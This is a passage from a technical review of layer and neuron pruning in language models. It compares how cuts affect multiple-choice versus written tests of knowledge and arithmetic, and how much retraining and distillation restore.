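These results all come from models trained after the cut, so they are consistent with the collapse in the smaller models. They show that a large model can reason at length with far fewer layers once it has adapted. Removing more layers still lowered scores in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2*, which shortened a 62-layer reasoning model and trained each version on 6 billion tokens. The average reasoning score was 51.5 with 56 layers, 47.4 with 54 and 44.9 with 52. Only four layers in each version contained attention, so the layer counts aren't directly comparable with those of an ordinary transformer. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* extends layer removal to Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model with 64 layers, but evaluates it by perplexity and short multiple-choice tests rather than long reasoning.

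### Thinner layers instead of fewer

Some of the reported losses in pruned reasoning models come from removing neurons within layers rather than whole layers. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long-Short Contrastive Pruning* (Jing, Kang and colleagues, 2026) kept all 28 layers of a 7B reasoning model and removed 4,338 of the 18,944 neurons in each layer's MLP, which cut 20% of the parameters in the layers' weight matrices. With the paper's baseline method, the model lost 3.1 points on MATH-500, 1.9 on GSM8K and 14.0 on the average of AIME24 and AIME25.

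The model also wrote more. Its average thinking length on GSM8K doubled from 386 to 799 tokens, and most of the increase came from responses that it finished. On AIME, the share of responses that hit the token limit rose by 13 percentage points.

On AIME24 alone, accuracy fell from 55.8% to 42.3%. Qwen3-8B scored 14.8% after losing two of its 36 layers, a much smaller share of its parameters. Thinning every layer may harm long reasoning less than removing a few whole layers. However, the models differ, and Jing and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response.

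Which neurons are removed can matter even more than how many. Jing and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed MLP neurons amounting to 25% of Qwen3-8B's parameters. When they chose the neurons by their activity on the problem texts alone, average AIME accuracy fell from 61.4% to 2.2%. When they instead used the full model's responses and gave more weight to the parts that pruning damaged most, the pruned model scored 25.7%.

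## 2025 to 2026: lost ability or a harder answer format

Most of the experiments in which knowledge survived let the model choose among options, and most of those in which arithmetic failed made it write out a solution. A reduced model may therefore fail GSM8K because it can no longer calculate, or because it can no longer write a reliable answer of any kind. Separating the two explanations takes four kinds of test:

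| | Chosen from given options | Written out |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | MMLU | NQ-Open, TriviaQA |
| **Arithmetic** | MathQA, one-digit problems | GSM8K, MATH500 |

Tests in the same row would suffer equally if only the ability mattered, as would tests in the same column if only the format mattered. An early attempt to fill the top right cell was the chain-of-thought version of MMLU, on which Gromov and colleagues found fairly level scores at first.

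### One exam, three scoring methods

The most direct way to test the effect of format is to keep the questions fixed. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song and colleagues removed each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in turn and scored MMLU in three ways:

- The software compares the likelihoods of the answer options.
- The software scores an answer token by token as a continuation of the prompt.
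- The model writes until it reaches a final answer, and the software marks the result.

With both likelihood methods, accuracy fell mainly when one of the earliest layers was removed. With written answers, removing middle and deep layers also lowered it substantially. The questions were the same, so the subject of the exam can't explain this difference. A layer can therefore look dispensable in one damage profile and important in another, even for the same model and exam.

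Song and colleagues attribute the extra drops to multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency, which they believe require the network's full depth. The drops could also come from answers that a scoring program can't read. MMLU prompts usually list the options, so a written answer may need only one letter. A model that has lost a layer might start with an unnecessary phrase, restate the question or never name a letter. These faults don't affect likelihood scoring, but a program that looks for a letter in the text may find none. Song and colleagues don't separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, so their experiment shows that format matters but not why.

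### Written knowledge fails along with written arithmetic

He and colleagues removed eight attention parts or eight MLP parts from Mistral-7B-Instruct, without healing, and gave the model both kinds of test. The top right cell of the table shows one of their results.

| Test | Answer | Full model | 8 attention parts removed | 8 MLP parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Chosen | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
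| OpenBookQA (school science) | Chosen | 47.0 | 46.8 | 41.2 |
| WinoGrande | Chosen | 78.8 | 80.0 | 71.1 |
| GSM8K | Written | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open | Written | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | Written | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | Written | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Without the eight MLP parts, the model's corrected retention was 92% on MMLU but only 7% on NQ-Open. The answers in NQ-Open are short facts that require no calculation. If the cut had damaged only arithmetic, retention should have been about as high on NQ-Open as on MMLU.

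Removing attention parts did less damage, which makes the comparison more informative. The model kept 75% of its score on both GSM8K and NQ-Open, while its MMLU score hardly changed. If the answer format alone caused the losses, we would expect written arithmetic and written knowledge to fall equally, as they did here. But the losses differed on other written tests. The model kept 59% of its NarrativeQA score and almost none of its MBPP score.

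A GSM8K score of zero is little evidence of lost arithmetic ability if the model can no longer form sentences. He et al. reproduce several answers to the problem about Natalia's clips, all from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The model still wrote a correct solution with four attention parts or four MLP parts missing. With eight MLP parts missing, it produced a string of words ending in repetitions of "your and your", and with eight attention parts missing, it produced mostly digits and fragments of code. Such a breakdown would also ruin an answer about history. Mistral still answered many questions correctly with eight attention parts missing, so the point at which text breaks down differs between models.

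He and colleagues also used tests in which the model neither writes an answer nor chooses from options. E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral-7B trained for search, turns a query and each document into vectors and ranks the documents by cosine similarity. Its average score over 13 collections fell from 58.9 to 56.8 without eight MLP parts and to 53.4 without eight attention parts. Removing MLP parts harmed search less than removing attention parts, but it harmed writing far more. The search and writing models were trained differently, which may explain some of this reversal. Still, a single measure of how badly a cut damages a model is unlikely to predict both results.

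Removing whole layers can produce the same contrast. In *POP*, a separate group (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used Block Influence to remove a quarter of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MMLU fell only from 68.3 to 65.8, while GSM8K fell from 79.7 to 0.4 and HotpotQA from 55.7 to 3.8. The long-context version of HotpotQA used here supplies the passages that contain the answer, so it depends less on stored facts than NQ-Open does.

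The other two models in that experiment also did much worse on multiple choice. After the same kind of cut, MMLU fell from 75.0 to 33.9 in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B and from 71.5 to 23.8, no better than guessing, in Gemma-3-12B. GSM8K fell below 1% in both. The contrast between chosen and written answers appears only when a cut is mild enough for the model to keep ranking the options correctly.

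### From a small change to a wrong token

To explain the contrast, He and colleagues trace the damage through the steps that turn a hidden vector h into the next token. The logits are z = Wh, where W is the output matrix, and the probabilities are p = softmax(z/T), where T is the temperature.

At each generated token, they ran the intact Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and compared one layer's output with and without its attention or MLP part. The hidden vectors and the logits computed from them stayed very similar, except at the first and last layers, but the probabilities often changed a great deal.

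For a small change Δh in the hidden vector, the loss of cosine similarity is approximately

1 − cos(h, h + Δh) ≈ ‖Δh⊥‖² / (2‖h‖²),

where Δh⊥ is the part of the change at right angles to h. If this part is a tenth as long as h, the similarity falls by only 0.005. The same formula applies to the logits, and He and colleagues found that the output matrix made the right-angled part even smaller relative to the whole.

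Softmax probabilities depend on the absolute differences between logits. At a temperature of 1, raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7, whether the logit rises from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 101. A change that is small relative to the whole logit vector can therefore have a large effect on the probabilities of the top tokens.

In a hypothetical example, a model has a vocabulary of four tokens. When the prompt is a multiple-choice question, the model gives "The" and "It" a much higher probability of coming next than the option letters.

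| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 12 | 11 | 72.9% | 26.8% |
| It | 11 | 12 | 26.8% | 72.9% |
| A | 6 | 6 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0.07% | 0.07% |

The two sets of logits have a cosine similarity of 0.997, but the probabilities have a similarity of only 0.65. A model that writes its most probable token now starts with a different word. Likelihood scoring still selects A, because A is still more probable than B. The new word may be harmless here, but if the two most probable tokens were 24 and 26 in the middle of a calculation, the same swap would make the answer wrong.

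He and colleagues also estimate the change in the probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) under the full model's probabilities p, where q is the reduced model's probability for the same token. For small changes in the logits, it is approximately

KL(p‖q) ≈ Var(Δz) / (2T²).

The variance weights each token by its original probability, so changes to likely tokens count most. Adding the same number to every logit gives a variance of zero and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example, the formula gives 0.39 and the exact value is 0.46. The estimate is rough because a change of 1 isn't very small.

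However, the softmax never changes the order of the tokens. In the example, "It" had already overtaken "The" in the logits, so software that always picks the most probable token would make the same choice without computing probabilities. The amplification matters when the software draws tokens at random, but it can't by itself explain a wrong token when the software always takes the top one. In that case, the choice changes only if the change in the logits is larger than the gap between the leading tokens.

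The same point applies to the option letters. He and colleagues found that they are usually among the improbable tokens in the tail of the distribution, where probabilities shift much less. But although A's probability of 0.18% can't fall by much in absolute terms, the answer depends on its ratio to B's probability. If A's logit fell by more than 1 while B's stayed the same, likelihood scoring would switch to B. A better reason for the robustness of multiple choice is that the right option is compared with only three alternatives instead of about 150,000, and the model has to get this comparison right only once.

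### Errors that return as input

Errors can also feed back into the model when it writes an answer, because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next. He and colleagues compared the full Qwen model with a version missing eight attention parts as each wrote an answer. At the first token, the two models had similar hidden vectors, logits and probabilities. As the answers grew, the similarity of the hidden vectors declined gradually, while that of the probabilities dropped sharply.

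Both models generate the first token from the same text. After that, each model's input also includes its own answer so far, and attention carries earlier errors forward in two ways. The vectors for earlier tokens have changed, so later tokens get different information from them. The model may also weight those tokens differently. An MLP part has neither problem because it works on one token's vector at a time. Scoring the likelihood of a single letter avoids this feedback because the model's input never includes its own output.

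Some of the measured divergence may be harmless. In the clips problem, the full model and the version missing four attention parts both reached 72, but with different wording. Their predictions would differ from the first different word onward, even though both solutions are correct. He and colleagues used only this problem to compare the models across an answer. Having the reduced model continue the full model's text would separate new damage at each token from damage carried over from earlier text.

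Another experiment shows that deep layers matter much more when a model writes than when it reads. The model first reads the whole prompt at once, and each layer stores two vectors per token, the key and the value, which are used by later tokens through attention. The model then writes one token at a time. To estimate each layer's importance in both stages, He, Fu and colleagues multiplied the layer's contribution by a gate, g, which is 1 for an intact layer and 0 for a removed one. They used the average squared derivative of the loss with respect to g to estimate how much removing the layer would raise the loss. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the deepest layers had importance close to zero while the model read the prompt and the highest importance while it wrote.

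The researchers then skipped about the last third of the layers for every prompt token except the final one, computing only the keys and values in those layers, and used the full model to generate the answer. The GSM8K score fell only from 79.7 to 77.3, and the HotpotQA score from 55.7 to 53.5. Removing fewer layers during both prompt processing and generation had reduced both scores almost to zero.

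These results fit the format explanation, since the deep layers barely need to process the question but must process the answer. They also fit a loss of arithmetic. The model does much of its calculating while it writes a GSM8K solution, so it would need the layers that calculate at the same time as the layers that help choose words.

### Answers that drop from first place

A model that writes a wrong answer may still rank the right one near the top. *The Benchmark Illusion* examines this by zeroing half of Qwen3-8B's weights instead of removing layers. The test supplies a passage with each question, so it measures reading more than stored knowledge. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The first token of the expected answer had fallen to third place in the pruned model's ranking, but the model still chose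 that answer from a list. The marking was also strict, since "the 15th century" counted as wrong even though it includes 1427.

The main comparison uses questions that the intact model could answer in both formats. After pruning, the model could still choose the correct answer but no longer write it for 12% of these questions in English and 39% in Swahili. In such cases, the expected first token had a median rank of 3.5 across the nine languages, out of a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so these are near misses like the swap in the worked example.

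Sampling several answers at random recovers many of the correct answers lost to pruning. Pruning lowered the accuracy of the most probable answer from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten random samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding one solved example to the prompt also narrowed the gap between the intact and pruned models, from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili. The example may help partly by showing the expected answer format.

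The kind of loss also depends partly on model size. In the smaller Qwen3 models, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as written accuracy, so pruning seems to have removed even the ability to identify the answer. Phi-3-mini is also small but behaved more like the larger Qwen models, so size alone doesn't determine which kind of loss occurs.

An older experiment shows that abilities can differ in robustness even when the answer format stays the same. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023), models wrote short answers either from memory or with supporting evidence in the prompt. The researchers could zero 30% to 40% of the weights before average accuracy on two memory tests fell by more than 5% of its original value, and 50% to 60% before it fell that far on two tests with evidence. Recall was more fragile, which makes it harder to treat knowledge as robust in general.

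Supporting text also helped when models chose their answers. Song and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on school science questions with and without such text. With it, the model scored higher, and removing almost any layer reduced its accuracy less. The loss therefore depends partly on what a question requires in both formats.

### Arithmetic with a one-digit answer

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha and colleagues tested whether a reduced model can still calculate when it doesn't have to write a solution, as it should if format is the whole explanation. They used prompts such as "Question: What is (7 + 5) - 6? Answer:". Considering only the digits 0 to 9, they checked whether the right one had the highest probability, which guessing would achieve 10% of the time. They also recorded how far the log probability of the right digit changed from that of the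 full model.

The researchers repeated the 200-problem test after removing each layer in turn. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing a layer near the middle substantially lowered both accuracy and log probability. Removing layers in the same region also lowered performance on GSM8K. Errors can't accumulate over a one-digit answer, and the scoring excludes irrelevant words, so part of the GSM8K loss must come from arithmetic itself.

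Larger cuts gave the same result. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy across three model families to 29%, and retraining recovered only part of the loss. The intact Llama model scored about 60%.

In these problems, the model can't write down the 12 before it subtracts 6, so the test may overestimate how much depth written arithmetic needs. The problems are also close to the limit of what the intact model can do, so a small loss of precision could change many answers.

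Two experiments on Llama 3 models support the view that removing layers damages arithmetic ability specifically. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) uses three-digit additions with one-token answers, all of which the intact model solved. Accuracy collapsed when attention was switched off from layer 16 or earlier through the last layer, but stayed essentially unchanged when the switch-off began at layer 17 or later.

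*All for One* (2025) tested one layer at a time by stopping the last token of a problem from attending to any other token except a marker at the start of the text. Doing this in layer 15 greatly reduced accuracy on every mental arithmetic task, and layer 16 mattered for all but two. Very few of the 64 attention heads in these two layers were needed. On one pair of tasks, removing nearly 60 of them preserved 95% of the accuracy.

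Together, the two experiments suggest that the last token collects the numbers by about layer 16 and that later layers can finish the calculation without further attention. This agrees with Nepal and colleagues' finding that attention mattered in Llama's layer 15 but hardly at all in layer 18. Neither experiment shows whether factual recall would survive the same interventions.

MathQA, the other test in the chosen-arithmetic cell, provides weaker evidence. Song and colleagues found that a single removal lowered standard accuracy by at most about 6 points, and MathQA's word problems test reading as well as calculation.

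Written solutions contain the kind of errors expected from the one-digit test. In an example from Shrestha and colleagues, Gary starts with 4 chickens and later has 8 times as many, each laying 6 eggs a day. A pruned model correctly calculated the 32 chickens and chose the right multiplications for the weekly egg total. But it gave 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, and 364 × 7 as 2,448 instead of 2,548. The text is fluent and the plan is correct, so poor writing probably doesn't explain the failure.

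### Brackets, loops and summaries

The repetition measures that Shrestha and colleagues used did not track the drops in scores after single-layer removals. This rules out repetitive loops as the main cause of the drops, but not a slightly higher error rate per token, because a solution with one wrong digit is no more repetitive than a correct one.

Code provides more detail because a failed program returns an error message. Shrestha and colleagues used these messages to sort failures into unbalanced brackets, undefined variables and other invalid syntax. The program with the mismatched bracket was meant to find the fewest changes needed to make a list read the same in both directions. It compared the right pairs of items and counted the differences, so its method was correct.

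Removing Qwen's layer 23 increased bracket errors, which suggests that the model lost a particular skill, but the researchers tested this only by having it write programs. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to a round and a square bracket where a correct program has a closing bracket would test the skill without requiring the model to write a program. Some of the Mistral failures had more to do with format. Removing certain layers caused the model to write malformed markers around its code, which can make the testing software reject a program even if the code is correct.

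XSum scores didn't collapse after most single-layer removals, so a long answer alone isn't enough to cause a collapse. The writing may still have been damaged.

Larger cuts complicate this picture. After removing several layers, Shrestha and colleagues retrained the models and measured their raw retention:

| Model and cut | GSM8K | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 7 layers with low Block Influence | 33% | 86% |
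| Llama-3.1-8B, 2 layers from the end of the stack | 87% | 4% |

The Qwen model lost most of its mathematics but could still summarize, while the Llama model did the reverse. Mistral kept no more than 11% of its XSum score after losing about a quarter of its layers, whichever method the researchers used. Removing layers therefore doesn't affect all written tests alike. But the Llama and Qwen results come from different models and different cuts, and a low XSum score could partly reflect answers in the wrong style or of the wrong length.

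### How far each cell can be trusted

The most extensive evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of knowledge. It shows that many models can lose a substantial share of their layers and still rank a few options correctly, but not that they can still use that knowledge in other formats. Even the multiple-choice finding doesn't hold for every model, since MMLU scores collapsed in Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

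Far fewer tests have measured knowledge through written answers, and their results conflict. NQ-Open scores collapsed along with GSM8K scores when Mistral lost eight MLP parts, but Nepal and colleagues found much smaller losses on TriviaQA than on mathematics when they removed single layers. The size of the cut may explain the difference. A model missing one later layer usually still writes fluently, so a specific loss of arithmetic can be noticeable, but a larger cut may damage all writing and obscure that loss. TriviaQA's lenient marking may also have made its losses appear smaller.

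Arithmetic in which the model chooses from given answers provides the best evidence of a loss that format can't explain, but it is the least tested combination of ability and answer format. This evidence comes mainly from 200 one-digit problems and from experiments with attention in Llama 3. There are many tests of arithmetic with written answers, but all of them measure calculation together with the ability to write a long answer in which small errors matter.

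Both explanations are needed. The answer format explains why models can fail written knowledge tests while keeping their MMLU scores, and a loss of arithmetic explains why they choose the wrong digit even when they don't have to write a solution. How much each contributes to a typical GSM8K drop is still unknown. He and colleagues didn't test multiple-choice arithmetic, and Shrestha and colleagues didn't test written knowledge. A better experiment would test one reduced model on both knowledge and arithmetic, each in multiple-choice and written form, with the same number of options in both multiple-choice tests and answers of the same length in both written tests.

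## 2026: what retraining restores

A model may score low after layer removal because it has lost an ability or because it can't use one it still has. Further training can help tell these cases apart. If the remaining layers still hold the ability but one of them now receives unfamiliar input, a little training should correct the mismatch and restore the score. If the missing layers did a calculation that no other layer does, the rest of the model has to learn it, which should take much longer or fail.

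A score that returns after retraining doesn't prove that the ability survived the cut, because training can also teach it anew. A score that stays low may only mean that the researchers used too little data, unsuitable data or a poor learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The amount of training helps to distinguish recovery from new learning. Gromov and colleagues retrained their models on at most 328 million tokens, which is hardly enough to teach the subjects of MMLU, whereas researchers at Nvidia retrained a shortened Llama model on 94 billion.

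### Multiple-choice scores return easily

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, removed the last eight of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 32 layers. They then trained only the output matrix and the last three remaining layers, using Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 instructions with answers. Average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests was 58.1% with Alpaca and 59.8% with another dataset, Dolly, compared with 63.0% for the full model. Guessing would score about 31%, so retention corrected for guessing was 84% with Alpaca and 90% with Dolly.

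Training the output matrix alone brought the model to 56.0%, only seven points below the full model. This fits the idea of a broken connection, since the cut makes the output matrix read the stream eight layers earlier than before.

LoRA, which adds small trainable parts to every layer, reached only 52.7%. Lu and colleagues trained it at a learning rate of 0.00001, a twentieth of the rate Shrestha and colleagues later used for a similar method, so the low score may be due more to this setting than to LoRA itself.

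The choice of training data mattered even more. Training on MMLU data instead of Alpaca lowered the average to 41.7% and MMLU accuracy from 65.7% to 58.9%. Training on questions like a test's own can therefore do more harm than general training.

The eight tests cover common sense, school science and exam questions in English and Chinese. None requires a written answer, so the results don't show whether retraining restored arithmetic. The final version of the paper, by Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), extends the method to Llama-3-70B and reports gains of 4% to 10% over earlier pruning methods.

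### Learning from the full model's answers

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha and colleagues also tested written answers. They had each full model answer about 90,000 prompts from Dolci, another instruction dataset, and trained the shortened model to reproduce those answers. The training used QLoRA and needed only one graphics processor. The table shows average raw retention with about a quarter of the layers removed by Block Influence.

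| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | Four written tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 63.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 85.9% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80.5% | 46.8% |

Correcting Llama's average for guessing lowers it from 90% to about 84%, which reduces the gap between the two kinds of test from 27 points to 20. Llama's individual scores divide less neatly:

| Test | Raw retention | Corrected retention |
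|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 98% | 97% |
| HellaSwag | 83% | 70% |
| GSM8K | 76% | 76% |
| XSum | 75% | 75% |
| HumanEval+ | 63% | 63% |
| MBPP+ (short Python programs) | 39% | 39% |

After correction, Llama kept more of its GSM8K score than of its HellaSwag score. Programming lowers the written average more than mathematics does.

When Shrestha and colleagues retrained Llama on the answers that come with Dolci, it kept only 7% of its XSum score, compared with 75% when they used the full model's answers. The missing layers and the prompts were the same, so most of the apparent loss in summarizing came from the training data.

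MMLU is a similar example. Lu and colleagues also removed eight layers from this Llama model by Block Influence, then trained it with LoRA on Alpaca's answers. The retrained model scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Shrestha and colleagues trained theirs on the full model's answers to Alpaca's prompts, and it scored 65.7%, close to the full model's 67.9%. The two groups used different learning rates and measured Block Influence on different texts, so they may not have removed exactly the same layers. Even so, a score at chance after retraining is weak evidence that an ability is gone.

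### Which layers are missing

MMLU doesn't always recover better than arithmetic. The next table compares three ways of choosing which seven of Qwen-2.5-7B's 28 layers to remove, all followed by training on the full model's answers to Dolci. The MMLU figures are corrected for guessing.

| Choice of layers | MMLU retention | GSM8K retention |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest Block Influence | 31% | 33% |
| Backward from the end | 59% | 15% |
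| Greedy, by benchmark score | 55% | 58% |

With Block Influence and with the greedy method, knowledge and arithmetic suffered about equally. Only the cut from the end produced the familiar contrast.

That cut includes layer 23, which Nepal and colleagues found critical for mathematics in this model. Shrestha and colleagues also tried shorter cuts from the end, which show what happened to GSM8K as the cut reached it:

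| Model | Layers removed | GSM8K retention after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 95%, 79%, 42%, 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2, 3, 6, 8 | 87%, 89%, 76%, 63% |

If layer numbers start at 0, Qwen loses layer 23 between the third and fifth deletions. Its retention fell by about 18 points per layer over that interval, only slightly more than the 16 points for the third deletion. Without retraining, removing layer 23 alone had reduced the model's mathematics accuracy by 60% to 80%. With retraining, its GSM8K retention was still 42% after four other layers were removed too, so retraining can partly make up for the loss of a critical layer.

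Cutting eight layers from the end of Llama left its critical layers, 15 and 18, in place, but its GSM8K score still fell by more than a third. Layers that seem dispensable when removed one at a time therefore together contribute to arithmetic.

### Practice on GSM8K

General instructions might be poor training data for relearning mathematics. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues had each full model write eight solutions to every problem in GSM8K's training set, for a total of 59,784 examples. They kept a tenth for validation and trained all the weights of the shortened model on the rest for two passes. For Qwen, they also used GSM8K training problems to choose which seven layers to remove, based on the layers' effect on performance. They removed eight layers each from Llama and Mistral, chosen by cosine similarity.

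Immediately after layer removal, Llama solved 0.9% of the test problems and Qwen solved 2.1%. The table compares the recovery of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with the results of general training on Dolci.

| Model | Full model | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% | 18.2% |

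The training examples cover only about 7,500 different problems. This is probably too few to teach a model arithmetic from scratch, so much of what Llama and Qwen regained must come from abilities the remaining layers still had. Their scores of around 1% and 2% after the cut made the loss look much larger than it was.

None of the models returned to its original level, which Shrestha and colleagues take as evidence that the gap isn't due to unsuitable training data or to QLoRA. But Llama and Mistral did better after general training than after training on GSM8K, so they can regain more than their scores after GSM8K training suggest. Similarly, Lu and colleagues' model did worse on MMLU after training on MMLU data.

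Reinforcement learning brought further gains. The researchers took models that had lost seven layers and had already been trained on Dolci, then rewarded them for correct answers to GSM8K problems. Qwen's retention rose from 33% to 42%. Mistral's accuracy reached 28.5%, about 62% of its original score, but dropped sharply when training continued beyond 1,500 steps. The amount of ability recovered clearly depends on the training method, and researchers have not spent long looking for better methods.

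### One-digit arithmetic after retraining

Shrestha and colleagues repeated their one-digit arithmetic test after retraining. The average had fallen to 29% after the cut, and training on the full models' answers recovered part of the loss. Llama ended at about 50%, compared with 60% before the cut. After subtracting the 10% that guessing earns from both scores, Llama kept about 80% of its accuracy, close to the 76% it kept on GSM8K.

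Some of the damage to arithmetic itself therefore remained after the training. Shrestha and colleagues call the remaining gap a lower bound on the error that pruning introduces, and expect it to grow in longer problems. Longer problems give errors more chances to accumulate, but they also let the model write down intermediate results.

### Long reasoning regains its form first

Wang and colleagues found that removing one to three layers severely damages long reasoning, and they tried to repair the damage by retraining. They trained on either 1,000 math and science problems or 10,000 math problems, all with long worked solutions, and updated either all the weights or only the small set that LoRA adds. Updating all the weights on the 10,000 problems worked best. It helped most when two or three layers were missing, but accuracy stayed far below the full model's, and the gap widened as the thinking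 budget grew. With one layer missing, the gains were small and inconsistent.

The visible signs of damage were much easier to remove. Before retraining, up to 100% of a pruned model's responses to AIME24 problems got stuck in loops. Afterwards, no version looped in more than 3% of its responses. The fine-tuned versions of s1.1-7B also checked their work an average of 2.2 times per response and revised a step 2.3 times, about as often as the intact model. But they set fewer subgoals, 3.6 per response instead of 5.0.

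After fine-tuning, a model can finish its response and still reason worse than it did before. On the AIME24 problem about squares of primes that divide n⁴ + 1, s1.1-7B with one layer missing found the right prime, 17, before it got stuck in a loop. After fine-tuning, it finished, but it claimed that the prime is 11 because 5⁴ leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, when the remainder is actually 9. It then gave 5 as its final answer instead of 110.

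Some versions recovered much better than the overall results suggest. After LoRA training on 1,000 solutions, Qwen3-8B without layers 34 and 33 solved 93.4% of MATH500 and 56.7% of AIME24. Without layers 20 and 17, its best AIME24 score was 20.0%. This may be because removing layers near the end mainly breaks the connection to the output, while removing middle layers takes away part of the computation.

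The comparison is fragile, however. For every version, Wang and colleagues tried five learning rates and chose the one that scored best on the benchmark they were reporting. For the version without layers 34 and 33, AIME24 accuracy ranged from 20.0% to 56.7% depending on the rate, with no steady trend, and the test has only 30 problems. The MATH500 results can't be used to check the comparison, because the paper prints the same five scores for Qwen3-8B without layers 20 and 17 as for a version of s1.1-7B, which is probably a copying error.

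Wang and colleagues don't rule out that retraining on a much larger scale could restore long reasoning, but they expect doing so to require something close to the original training data, which few developers publish.

### Half the layers and 94 billion tokens

The largest experiment of this kind is Minitron, a family of shortened models from Nvidia. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reduced Llama-3.1-8B to 4.5 billion parameters in two ways. One version has 16 full-size layers instead of 32. The other keeps all 32 layers but makes them narrower, with shorter vectors in the stream and fewer neurons in each MLP part. The team then trained both versions on 94 billion tokens to match the full model's token probabilities, a method called distillation.

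| Test | Full model | 16 layers | 32 narrower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| HellaSwag | 81.8 | 73.2 | 76.1 |
| XL-Sum (English summaries) | 30.0 | 27.2 | 28.7 |
| MBPP | 42.3 | 30.7 | 32.4 |
| GSM8K | 48.6 | 16.8 | 41.2 |

The two versions differ by less than three points on four of these tests, but on GSM8K the narrower version kept 85% of the full model's score and the 16-layer version only 35%. Both versions have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same amount of text, so those factors don't explain the gap. Having to write out an answer doesn't explain it either, since summaries and programs also require that. This is some of the best evidence that arithmetic needs depth in particular.

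But the comparison isn't entirely fair to the 16-layer version. Sreenivas and colleagues chose which block of layers to remove by accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of understanding pronouns that involves no calculation. The best block, layers 16 to 31, included layer 18, one of two layers that Nepal and colleagues found critical for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a different block might have preserved the GSM8K score. The training may also have suited the narrower version better. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, recommends matching the full model's intermediate vectors as well as its output when many layers are removed, but Sreenivas and colleagues matched only the output.

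They then trained both versions further, first on mathematics and code, then on following instructions and on preferences between answers. GSM8K accuracy rose to 71.1% with 16 layers and 79.8% with 32 narrower ones, compared with 83.8% for a full-size Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions. Sixteen layers are therefore enough to solve most GSM8K problems, but the model may have relearned much of this ability from the mathematics data rather than kept it through the cut. The narrower version stayed ahead on GSM8K, while the 16-layer version was slightly better on MMLU, with 61.2% against 59.9%.

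Shrestha and colleagues took the 16-layer version as it was before this additional training and trained it on the full model's answers to Dolci's prompts, which brought GSM8K accuracy to 23.9%. They report 49.2% retention, which corresponds to dividing by the base model's accuracy of 48.6%. Relative to the 79.3% scored by the instruction-tuned Llama in their other experiments, retention would be 30%.

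On the one-digit problems, halving the number of layers had lowered accuracy from 58% to 13%, barely above guessing, and the model didn't recover even after both rounds of training. So nearly 100 billion tokens of distillation don't guarantee that simple arithmetic returns. But the version that solves 71.1% of GSM8K wasn't tested on the one-digit problems, so we can't infer much from this result about what a 16-layer model can learn from suitable data. Shrestha and colleagues treat Minitron only as suggestive evidence, because it differs from their experiments in the size of the cut, the choice of layers, the data and the training.

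### Recovered or learned again

A model could learn a great deal from scratch with this much training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Small LLMs*. They trained a model with the Llama-3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens of web text, cut it from 32 layers to 16 with a version of Minitron's method, and retrained it on another 50 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained a 16-layer model from random weights on the same 50 billion tokens.

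The shortened model averaged 64.4% on eight multiple-choice tests, and the new model averaged 60.7%. Guessing would score about 34%, so the new model, which inherited no layers, had 88% of the margin over chance of the shortened model, which inherited half its layers. When Xu and colleagues instead trained the new model on all 250 billion tokens, it scored 66.2% and overtook the shortened model. The advantage of inherited layers also shrank with larger cuts and nearly vanished when only two layers remained.

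A good multiple-choice score after retraining on tens of billions of tokens is weak evidence that the remaining layers had kept the ability. The much smaller training runs of Lu and colleagues and of Shrestha and colleagues are more informative, because a model can learn little that is new from so few tokens.

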